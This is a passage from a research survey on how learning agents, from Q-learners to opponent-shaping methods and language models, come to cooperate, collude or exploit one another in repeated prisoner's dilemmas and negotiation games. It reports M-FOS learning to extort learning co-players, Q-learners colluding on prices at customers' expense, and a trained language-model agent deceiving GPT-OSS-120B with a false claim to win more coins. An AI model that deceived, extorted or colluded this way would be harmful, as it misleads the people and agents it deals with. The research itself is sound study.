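The threshold above which a learner gains by cooperating extends to a simple case with two remembered rounds. Suppose a co-player's probability of cooperating rises by w₁ if the learner cooperated last round and by w₂ if it cooperated the round before. Each extra cooperation then returns b(w₁ + w₂) in total, so the learner gains if w₁ + w₂ > c/b. As in the partner conditions, only the total matters, not how the co-player divides it between the two moves. This threshold doesn't apply if the co-player's response to one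 move depends on the other, as it does for two-tits-for-tat.

Longer memory supports cooperation in the evolutionary model of *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, but gradient learners may behave differently. The closest work on them uses adaptive dynamics, which assumes that the whole population uses one strategy and that this strategy moves continuously towards the slightly different one that would earn the most against it. This amounts to gradient learning by identical agents, so it leaves out the variety that allowed Wolfe and Plotkin's population to cooperate.

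*Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) plots strategies with one round of memory (reactive-1) as points, with p(C) and p(D) as coordinates, and finds that the population moves along a circle centred on TFT, so its distance from TFT stays constant. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, a population that starts more than 0.5 from TFT always moves towards defection, and about 80 per cent of evenly drawn strategies are that far away. A population that starts within about 0.35 always moves to full cooperation. GTFT is exactly 0.5 from TFT, so identical learners that start slightly more forgiving than GTFT move towards defection.

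For longer memories, the researchers proved that every path has a mirror image in which cooperation and defection swap roles and time runs backwards. They also split the dynamics into two parts, one driven by the players' average payoff and the other by the difference between their payoffs. Taken alone, the second part leaves 2ᴺ⁻¹ quantities unchanged when players remember N rounds. These results don't show where populations end up.

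LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, did calculate end points, but only for one round of memory. They also studied what they call counting strategies, which depend on how many players cooperated in the last round (zero, one or two). These strategies ignore who cooperated, whereas the counting strategies discussed so far ignore when the co-player cooperated. WSLS and GRIM are counting strategies in this new sense, but TFT is not.

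They followed populations from evenly spaced starting strategies, with a cost of only a tenth of the benefit, until each reached a resting point or the edge of the strategy space:

| Where the population ended | All memory-1 strategies | Strategies that ignore who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 28% | 26% |
| Full defection | 21% | 19% |
| Elsewhere on the edge | 45% | 31% |
| Equalizers | 6% | 23% |

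Knowing who had cooperated made little difference to how often populations reached full cooperation. Some of the cooperative end points may not be partners, because adaptive dynamics tests only small changes in strategy. A population that is stable against small changes can still lose to a co-player who behaves very differently.

LaPorte and colleagues also proved that a population that starts out ignoring who cooperated will continue to do so. It has no incentive to start using this information, since using it slightly doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Populations that already use it may come to use it less or more.

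Part of this result carries over to longer memories. Suppose the two players' moves differed only in the oldest round they remember. If a strategy responds the same way whichever player defected in that round, it continues to do so under adaptive dynamics. But this result again concerns who defected, not when, so it is still unknown whether gradient learners who start by counting a co-player's moves would learn to use the order of those moves.

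## Q-learners and win-stay, lose-shift

Gradient learning requires information about how a slight change in strategy would change the learner's payoff. Q-learning, a standard machine-learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, requires only the payoffs the learner receives. When two Q-learners with one round of memory play each other, they mostly end up always defecting (ALLD) or playing win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). They don't settle on tit-for-tat (TFT), for a reason that also rules out nearly every other reactive strategy.

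### A table of values

A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each move in each situation. With one round of memory, there are four situations (the possible outcomes of the last round) and two moves, so the table has eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total payoff from making move a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. A payoff one round later counts δ times as much, which has the same effect as the game continuing with probability δ after each round.

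After each round, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × larger entry in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and let δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Two players have just cooperated, and the learner's entry for cooperating again is 10, which is larger than its entry for defecting. If both cooperate again, the new evidence is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and the entry rises to 10.1. With continued cooperation, it would approach 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

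The learner usually makes the move with the larger entry. With a small probability ε it picks a move at random, because otherwise it might never discover that the move with the smaller entry has become the better one. This exploration looks like an execution error to the co-player.

Against a fixed strategy, a Q-learner finds a best reply if it tries every move in every situation often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate α. This guarantee doesn't hold when two Q-learners play each other, because each learner's changing strategy keeps changing the other's best reply.

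Apart from exploration, a Q-learner's strategy is deterministic, so it can't forgive a fixed share of defections as generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) does. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is the only deterministic reactive-1 partner, so Q-learners with one round of memory can become reactive partners only by learning TFT.

### Why TFT is not a resting point

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, let two players take turns learning. One learns the best reply to the other's current strategy, then the other does the same, and so on. Both can stop at the same strategy only if it is a best reply to itself after every history, a condition close to subgame perfection. Of the 16 deterministic memory-1 strategies, three meet it over a range of discount factors:

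| Strategy | Condition | In the donation game | At b = 1, c = 0.5 | At b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | None | None | Any δ | Any δ |
| GRIM | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ > c/b | δ > 0.5 | δ > 0.33 |
| WSLS | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | δ > c/(b − c) | Never | δ > 0.5 |

TFT can lead to mutual defection. Suppose the second player starts with TFT and δ is above c/b. Each time the first player cooperates, it loses c and gains b one round later, which is worth δb. The first player therefore learns to cooperate after every history, so it plays ALLC rather than TFT. On its turn, the second player learns to defect against ALLC. The first player then learns to defect as well, and both stay at ALLD.

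Longer reactive strategies have the same problem. As in the test for partners, a best reply to a reactive co-player needs only the player's own past moves. When one move is strictly better than the other, which one is better can depend only on the player's own past moves. But a reactive strategy depends only on the co-player's moves, so a reactive strategy that is its own unique best reply must ignore both players' moves. This leaves ALLC and ALLD, and ALLC is not a best reply to itself, so only ALLD remains. The result holds for any memory length, whether the strategy uses the order of the co-player's moves or only how often the co-player cooperated.

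The exception is when several replies are equally good. Every strategy, including GTFT itself, is a best reply to an equalizer such as GTFT, so a Q-learner facing GTFT has no reason to copy it, and small errors in its Q-table decide which move it prefers. With discounting, an equalizer that always returns cooperation must forgive defection with probability 1 − c/(δb). When δ = c/b, this probability is zero and the equalizer is TFT. This is the only case in the donation game in which Usui and Ueda's equations allow TFT.

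The argument also assumes that the players keep encountering every history. If two TFT players stopped exploring while cooperating, they would never reach the situations in which TFT is a mistake, and they could keep playing TFT indefinitely.

### Why WSLS is stable, and against whom

WSLS escapes this argument because it responds to the player's own last move too. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that it is an equilibrium by checking a single deviation. A WSLS player who defects once after mutual cooperation gets T and then P instead of R twice. With discounting, defecting gains nothing if

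T + δP ≤ R + δR, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

After mutual defection the comparison is the same, because the co-player will cooperate next. After a one-sided defection the co-player will defect next, so defecting saves the cost of cooperating and restores cooperation a round sooner. In the donation game, the threshold for δ is c/(b − c), so a learner that discounts the future at all needs b > 2c.

At b = 3 and c = 1, WSLS is a partner by a clear margin. Against ALLD it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector receives 3 in every second round and averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The WSLS player loses 1 in every second round and averages −0.5, less than the defector, so WSLS is still exploitable in the rival sense. Two learners that settle on WSLS therefore have no protection against a newcomer whose only goal is to earn more than they do.

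GRIM is also an equilibrium, but two GRIM players rarely cooperate with each other when they explore. Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move in 5 per cent of rounds. Two GRIM players stop cooperating as soon as either deviates, and start again only when both deviate at once. They therefore spend 2.5 per cent of rounds in mutual cooperation, compared with about 82 per cent for two WSLS players.

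### From mutual defection to WSLS

ALLD is always an equilibrium too, so learners might never reach WSLS. Bertrand and colleagues proved that they can reach it even from ALLD if both players act on the same table. In this setup, called self-play, the learner faces a copy of itself, so every change in its strategy also changes the copy's.

The starting values must be optimistic, meaning that the table rates cooperation more highly than the payoffs from mutual defection would justify. Take b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.6. After mutual defection, let the entries be 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, let them be 3 and 4. Defecting has the larger entry everywhere, so the players begin with ALLD. Without exploration, learning then goes through three stages:

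| Strategy | What the players do | Entry that decides the next change |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | Both defect every round | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 2 towards 0 and drops below 1 |
| Lose-shift | Both cooperate and both defect in turn | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 4 towards 1.875 and drops below 3 |
| WSLS | Both cooperate every round | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 3 towards 5, so nothing changes again |

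Under lose-shift, a player cooperates only after mutual defection. The players leave ALLD because the Q-value for defecting falls to its true level, while the Q-value for cooperating, which they haven't tried, stays too high. If the Q-value for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 0, they would have defected forever.

In this version of the proof, the players always make the same move, so neither ever experiences a one-sided defection. They have learned to cooperate, but their readiness to punish such a defection is left over from ALLD rather than learned.

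Bertrand and colleagues extended the result to learners that explore. If α and ε are small enough, the players reach WSLS or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof shows that exploratory moves are too rare in that time to disturb the rest of the table. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation was likely at low values of α and ε and absent at ε = 0.2. The payoffs favoured cooperation because, apart from a constant, they were those of a donation game in which the benefit is nine times the cost.

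The researchers also replaced the table with a small neural network, a method called deep Q-learning. They first trained the network against a random player, which teaches it to defect because a random player does not respond to cooperation. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. It also reached WSLS, but by a different route: it began to cooperate after one-sided defections, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. It learned from experience to punish one-sided defections, but started doing so only at around iteration 6,000.

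### Learners with separate tables

Self-play removes a major obstacle to cooperation. If only one of two separate learners tries cooperating after mutual defection, it gives up some payoff and gets nothing back in that round, so its Q-value for cooperating tends to fall.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied separate learners that used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Expected SARSA values the next situation by the average of its entries, weighted by how often the learner makes each move, whereas Q-learning uses the larger entry. One of their two games had the payoffs of a donation game with b = 1.25 and c = 0.25, and the learners discounted future payoffs only slightly (δ = 0.99 in most simulations).

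The first analyses removed all chance from the learning process. When both players switched immediately to the exact best reply, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies led to win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). When the players knew the average consequences of each move but adjusted their tables gradually, at most 40 to 50 per cent of random starting tables led to WSLS. The share was that high only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1.

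The researchers then had the players learn from samples of actual play, with a few thousand rounds before each change of strategy. The share of pairs at WSLS rose above 80 per cent, and for many settings it came close to 100. The shares at ALLD and GRIM first rose and then fell, which suggests that chance fluctuations dislodge players from those equilibria more easily than from WSLS. Noise also restored cooperation among Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners, but they reached GTFT instead of WSLS.

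Sandholm and Crites paired Q-learners in 1996 without obtaining much cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that the trials were too short and included too little exploration. Their own learners needed about a million rounds if they updated after every round, and about 100,000 if they learned from batches. The learning rate and discount factor also affect cooperation. For two players, the survey *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) divides combinations of these settings into regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection.

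### Learners that never stop exploring

Many researchers let exploration fade so the learners eventually settle. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept it constant, as a learner would have to in a changing environment. They proved that if the learning rate is low enough, such learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. A long run of exploratory moves can make a player appear to be using a different strategy, and the co-player may learn to respond to that. Neither WSLS nor ALLD is then permanent, so the important measure is how much time the players spend at each.

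A learner changes its strategy when its two entries for some situation swap places, so a strategy lasts longer if even its smallest gap between entries is wide. In the donation game with very little exploration, the smallest gap is c for ALLD and δ(b − c) − c for WSLS. WSLS should therefore outlast ALLD when

δ > 2c/(b − c),

which is twice the threshold for being an equilibrium at all. At b = 3 and c = 1, δ would have to exceed 1, so defection should dominate even though WSLS is a partner. At b = 5 and c = 1, δ must be above 0.5, or above 0.63 if the learners explore in 10 per cent of rounds.

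Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting tables for each and 200 million rounds per run. The rule scored about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. GRIM rarely appeared. The rule was better at predicting when mutual defection would stop prevailing than when mutual cooperation would start to prevail, because players near the boundary also sometimes took turns exploiting each other.

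More exploration raises this threshold, but it can help other kinds of learner. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that moderate exploration removed the defecting outcome when the players' moves also changed their environment.

### What a longer memory adds

A Q-learner without memory can't punish a co-player for defecting. Bertrand and colleagues summarise earlier work on such learners, which found no equilibrium where cooperating is worth more than defecting. The learners may still cooperate part of the time, at a point where their Q-values for the two actions are equal.

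With two rounds of memory, the number of cooperative equilibria grows. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, gives three new examples, with these conditions in the donation game:

| Strategy | Cooperates if | Condition | At b = 1, c = 0.5 | At b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed GRIM | Both cooperated two rounds ago | δ² > c/b | δ > 0.71 | δ > 0.58 |
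| Delayed WSLS | Both made the same move two rounds ago | δ² > c/(b − c) | Never | δ > 0.71 |
| Two-round all-or-none | Both made the same move in each of the last two rounds | δ + δ² > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.62 | δ > 0.37 |

The delayed strategies need more patient players than the originals because the punishment comes later. All-or-none punishes for longer than WSLS and can sustain cooperation at b = 1 and c = 0.5, where WSLS cannot. Hilbe and colleagues' evolving populations came to resemble all-or-none.

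All three strategies depend on when the moves occurred. Delayed GRIM cooperates if mutual cooperation came first and mutual defection second, but defects if they came in the opposite order. Order therefore matters for these equilibria, but only in combination with the player's own moves.

Ueda also proved that an equilibrium between players with short memories remains an equilibrium when both can remember more rounds. As in Press and Dyson's result, a learner gains nothing by responding to history that its co-player ignores. WSLS therefore remains an equilibrium, but so does ALLD, the bad one. A longer memory adds other equilibria that learners can settle into, and it enlarges the Q-table from 8 entries for one round to 32 for two and 128 for three.

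The same reasoning excludes TFT-ATFT, the two-round strategy that is both a partner and a rival when errors are rare. Suppose a TFT-ATFT player was the only one to cooperate in the last round. It cooperates next if both players defected in the round before that, but defects if it was the only defector in that earlier round. An opponent using the same strategy cooperates next in both cases, so each move has the same consequences in both and cannot be strictly best in one and strictly worst in the other.

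These results concern learners that adapt to each other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners with two rounds of memory against a pool that included fixed strategies, in games of 20 rounds. They rewarded the learners both for their own payoffs and for outscoring opponents. The resulting strategy, memory-two bilateral reciprocity (MTBR), copies the co-player's last move, except that it cooperates after an opening round in which it cooperated and the co-player defected, and after two rounds of mutual defection.

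MTBR is close to TFT, which shows that Q-learning can produce a nearly reactive strategy when the opponents and the goal are different. In a long game with Axelrod's payoffs, MTBR cooperates with ALLD once every three rounds. ALLD averages 2.33 per round, less than the 3 from full cooperation, while MTBR averages only 0.67. As with TFT, a single accidental defection later on would leave two MTBR players taking turns defecting, because the first exception applies only in the second round.

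### Pricing algorithms

Two competing sellers face a similar dilemma. Both profit if they both charge a high price, but each can earn more by undercutting the other. Mutual cooperation here makes customers pay more, and economists call it collusion.

Bertrand and colleagues credit Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) with showing in simulations that Q-learners can keep prices high by rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing software spread after 2017. Assad and colleagues found that the software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. Explicit agreements to fix prices are illegal, but Meylahn and Schäfer, citing legal scholars, write that collusion learned by algorithms is most likely legal under current antitrust law.

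High prices alone don't show that the sellers have learned a partner-like strategy. They may have stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin argue that fading exploration produces much of the apparent cooperation, and that the punishments may be a by-product of learning. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), enough exploration eliminates collusion among Q-learners in a standard pricing model. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports, from earlier experiments, that collusion can also break down when algorithms meet opponents they did not train with. A true partner would still give a new opponent no reason to undercut, but the opponent would first have to learn this.

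Slow learning is another practical obstacle, since a seller can't wait a million pricing periods. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learners in some runs, and each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's. It is uncertain how many sellers use such software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies offering repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning, but the 2025 survey found little evidence that Q-learning in particular is widespread.

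## Agents trained to influence how the other adapts

Gradient learners and Q-learners treat the co-player as a fixed part of the environment, although it is learning too. An agent that defects now may teach its co-player to defect later, but its update doesn't account for this. With opponent shaping, an agent chooses its strategy partly for its effect on what the co-player will learn.

Most of the experiments below use the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 a round and mutual defection earns 0. Some researchers subtracted 2 from every payoff, which has been added back in the figures here.

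### Looking one learning step ahead

The first method of this kind was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary gradient learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected payoff given its own strategy θ₁ and the co-player's strategy θ₂. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next step that an ordinary gradient learner would take in the co-player's place. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. The update has two terms:

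change in θ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here α and η are the two players' learning rates, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary gradient learning. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's payoff changes with the co-player's strategy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's strategy changes the direction of the co-player's learning. Their product moves the agent toward strategies that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

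With reactive-1 players, a gradient learner gains by cooperating more only if the other player's reciprocity, p(C) − p(D), is above c/b, which is 0.5 here. An agent can pass that threshold by raising p(C) and lowering p(D), so the extra term tends to push it towards tit-for-tat (TFT).

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents with memory-1 strategies. Most LOLA agents cooperated in the first round and whenever the co-player had just cooperated, and otherwise defected. The researchers plotted the individual response probabilities and summarised them as a rate of playing TFT:

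| Pair | Gradient | TFT rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | Exact | 20.8% | 0.02 |
| LOLA agents | Exact | 81.0% | 0.94 |
| Ordinary learners | Estimated from play | 20.0% | 0.02 |
| LOLA agents | Estimated from play | 66.4% | 0.83 |

The ordinary learners had a tit-for-tat (TFT) rate of about 20 per cent but earned almost nothing, so the rate can't be the share of pairs that cooperated by playing TFT. The difference between the two kinds of learner is still large.

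A LOLA agent accounts for the fact that its co-player would learn to exploit unconditional cooperation, which gives it an incentive to keep retaliating. LOLA can therefore produce reactive partners, which pairs of Q-learners almost never do.

Learners also have an incentive to adopt LOLA. When an ordinary learner played a LOLA agent, the learner earned 0.46 and the LOLA agent earned 0.72, but two LOLA agents earned 0.96 each. A more sophisticated version, which assumed that its co-player used LOLA, earned only 0.83 against a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues took these results as a sign that LOLA might be stable among gradient-based learning rules, but warned that a global search might find a way to exploit it.

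LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape the other player without having to adapt to being shaped. It also notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes.

### Extortion

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption about how the co-player learns. Its method, M-FOS, treats the whole learning process as one longer game. In each step of that game, the agent chooses a complete strategy, the two players play an episode, and the co-player updates its strategy by whatever method it uses. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most over 100 such steps. Unlike LOLA, it can accept early losses for much later gains.

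The researchers first paired M-FOS with ordinary gradient learners and other learning algorithms. They then tested it against a co-player that received M-FOS's next strategy in advance and played the best reply. Against this co-player, M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate strategy gives the co-player a reason to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains.

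For example, suppose a player cooperates 80 per cent of the time after a cooperation and never after a defection. The long-run payoffs depend on how often the co-player cooperates:

| Co-player cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| In half the rounds | In 40% of rounds | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always | In 80% of rounds | 1.2 | 0.6 |

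The extortioner always earns twice as much as its co-player, who still does best by cooperating every time. This reactive strategy is a rival, but it isn't a partner because it sometimes defects first. Two copies of it soon stop cooperating, since each returns only 80 per cent of the other's cooperation.

M-FOS earned 1.29 a round against the best-replying co-player and 1.49 against an ordinary gradient learner. The gradient learner averaged −0.14, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. M-FOS played TFT until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and defection faster than the learner could adapt.

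M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning 1.27 to LOLA's −0.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. When they used a policy-gradient method instead, both players earned just under 1.

A LOLA agent can thus lose heavily, even though pairs of LOLA agents usually arrive at TFT. Nobody can exploit a fixed TFT strategy for long, but a learner keeps changing its strategy, and a co-player can exploit how it changes. Foerster and colleagues point out that a learning agent in effect has unlimited memory. Checking whether it can be exploited therefore requires testing its learning rule as well as its final strategy.

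M-FOS agents could also cooperate with each other. Lu and colleagues first paired them with ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. The final strategies were mostly close to TFT, and each agent earned 0.99. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes both LOLA's discovery of TFT and M-FOS's discovery of extortion as surprises.

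### Sequence models that adapt during a game

LOLA and M-FOS both need special mechanisms for shaping the co-player. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did without them in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that process a game as a series of moves and payoffs. Each game lasts 100 rounds, and an agent can use information from all earlier rounds.

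An agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-1 strategy, whose probabilities of cooperating are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told which kind of co-player it has and must infer this from the moves.

One of the researchers' two training methods was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that compares an agent's payoffs with a learned estimate of its expected payoffs.

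The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is new. The network learns to predict the moves and payoffs in recorded games, starting with 200,000 games between random strategies. During play, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the total payoff Q(a) from each possible move a. It then chooses a move with a probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the network predicts for the agent's own move. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so an estimated gain of 10 points raises the odds of a move by only about 10 per cent. After every 20,000 games, they retrained the network on all the games so far, which built these small changes into its next predictions. They repeated this for 30 phases.

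With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain this result with a three-step mechanism from earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues. They tested each step separately.

1. **Adapting to the co-player.** An agent trained only against random strategies learned to recognise its co-player's behaviour and switch to a best reply during the game. The network's parameters don't change while it plays, so the adaptation depends entirely on what it has seen in the current game. Researchers call this in-context learning.
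2. **Extorting an adaptive agent.** The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unequal terms. With PPI it earned about 0.9 a round, less than full cooperation would have brought but more than its co-player got. With A2C it earned about 1.25, although its irregular play looked less like ordinary extortion.
3. **Mutual extortion.** When two of these extortioners trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative during a game, and further training reinforced the change. With A2C, some pairs later returned to defection, which the researchers blame on unstable training.

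The simple extortioner from the earlier example shows why the third step is plausible. Its degree of reciprocity is 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.5, so any opponent, including another extortioner, gains by cooperating more. The trained agents' strategies are more complicated, but they put similar pressure on each other to cooperate.

In the mixed population, all three steps happen together. The random strategies force agents to stay adaptable, which makes them worth extorting, and the learners' attempts to extort each other lead to cooperation. Partway through training, the agents began each game by trying to extort the co-player, then cooperated more as it went on.

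Two further experiments support this explanation. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the agents ended up defecting. For PPI, they also replaced the initial games with random sequences of moves, so those agents had no early experience of co-players responding to them.

Agents also ended up defecting when they still faced random strategies but the co-player was identified at the start of each game. They received either the random strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that the co-player was another learner. They no longer had to infer anything from the co-player's moves, so they had less reason to adapt during a game, and other learners had less adaptation to influence. Extra information made the outcome worse, as it did for the memory-1 learner that lost to a reactive one.

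### Are these agents partners, and do they use order?

Weis and colleagues measured payoffs and how often the agents cooperated, but not how the final agents responded to particular histories. Their results therefore don't show whether the agents are nice, because an agent could cooperate in nearly every round and still sometimes be the first to defect.

Training exploiters against the final agents would have been the most direct way to look for violations of the partner condition, but the researchers trained them only against the agents from the first step. The A2C exploiter earned 1.25, more than the 1 that full cooperation brings, so the agent it faced was not a partner. The PPI exploiter earned 0.9, which doesn't settle whether the agent it faced was a partner. The final agents may also be exploitable, since they too must adapt to random strategies. Their cooperation could depend on both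 players being equally good at extortion.

The researchers also proved that PPI has equilibria under certain conditions. In these equilibria, no agent can improve its predictions of the games the current agents produce. But the proof doesn't show that the agents cooperate in these equilibria.

The agents can take in the order of all earlier moves, including their own, so they aren't restricted to reactive strategies. They also have to pay some attention to order to recognise a co-player. Suppose a co-player has cooperated in half the rounds. It might be copying the agent's moves or choosing at random, and the agent can't tell which from the total number of cooperations. The agent needs to know how often the co-player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

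Those four tallies are enough to identify a memory-1 strategy. The agent has to know which move followed which outcome, but not whether this happened early or late in the game. Weis and colleagues did not test whether their networks use any other information about the order of moves.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to serve as a learning rule for agents with memory-1 strategies. After each match, the network receives a similar tally for each outcome of the previous round, showing how often it occurred, how the co-player then moved and what the agent earned on average. The network uses these tallies to adjust the agent's strategy, without seeing the co-player's strategy or payoffs.

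This rule had the highest average normalised score in tournaments across five games, ahead of methods that did see their opponents' strategies. But its training did not rely purely on self-interest, because when two agents using the rule met, Lee and colleagues credited both with the average of their payoffs, which rewards cooperation directly.

### Advantage alignment

LOLA requires too much computation for large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. A move's advantage is the difference between the payoff expected after making it and the payoff expected in that situation generally. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage for the agent, A₁, is positive. Advantage alignment replaces A₁ with

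A₁ + βδSA₂

where A₂ is the co-player's advantage in the same round, S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more, δ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose β = 1, δ = 0.9, and cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the co-player. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, with S = 2, the total is 1.3 and training makes cooperation more likely. If it has gone badly, with S = −2, the total is −2.3 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

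Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's extra term has a similar form to advantage alignment's. They also proved that advantage alignment leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, including mutual defection, so its extra term doesn't push two agents that already always defect towards cooperation.

In their prisoner's dilemma experiment, the agents could see the full history of a 16-round game, but their average behavior over ten training runs closely resembled TFT, which needs only the co-player's last move. The researchers measured how often the agents cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, which could hide some influence from earlier moves.

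### Training language models on social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied advantage alignment to language models. Their prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs, so full cooperation earned each player 3 a round and mutual defection earned each 1. The instructions called the moves A and B and didn't name the game, to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

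Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each model only for its own payoff, made the models less cooperative. The payoffs of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it.

Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with advantage alignment, and its average payoff against itself was 2.96. When they removed the alignment term and kept the rest of the method, the average fell to 1.0. The trained model cooperated with an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) and lost only the first round against a constant defector (ALLD). They describe its play as tit-for-tat, but their evidence is payoffs and sample games rather than response probabilities.

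Even exact tit-for-tat is not quite a partner in a ten-round game, because a co-player can raise its average payoff per round from 3 to 3.2 by defecting in the last one.

The researchers also used two games in which players divide items that they value differently. In Split No-Comm, the players can't talk. In Trust-and-Split, they exchange messages first and can lie about how much they value the items. The average payoffs per round were:

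| Game | Aligned model against itself | Aligned model against a greedy agent | Greedy agent against the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | 109.8 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The greedy agents earned slightly more than the aligned model, so the model is exploitable in the rival sense. But they earned much less than two aligned models earned with each other, so greed left them worse off, as the partner condition requires, at least against these opponents. However, the aligned model was less generous than a typical partner and partly exploited agents that always cooperated in both games.

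Training did not always succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of eight runs was unstable, and in each of the other games, two of eight ended in greedy play. When the researchers tried the same settings in Trust-and-Split with Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs failed and the model produced malformed output.

Piche and colleagues also looked for weaknesses by training new agents to exploit a fixed opponent. In Trust-and-Split, such an agent began to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Agents trained against the aligned model learned to cooperate instead.

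This is closer to a partner test than anything in the study by Weis and colleagues, because the exploiters could search for a better reply and ended up cooperating. But they searched by gradient learning, starting from a fairly small model. LOLA had also withstood gradient-based exploiters before M-FOS beat it.

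## Strategies trained for tournaments

Opponents in a computer tournament are fixed programs, whereas agents that shape each other's learning face co-players that adapt. A strategy trained for a tournament can therefore exploit its opponents' weaknesses without causing them to change. Around 1980, Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two such tournaments, and tit-for-tat (TFT) won both. He advised later entrants not to be too clever.

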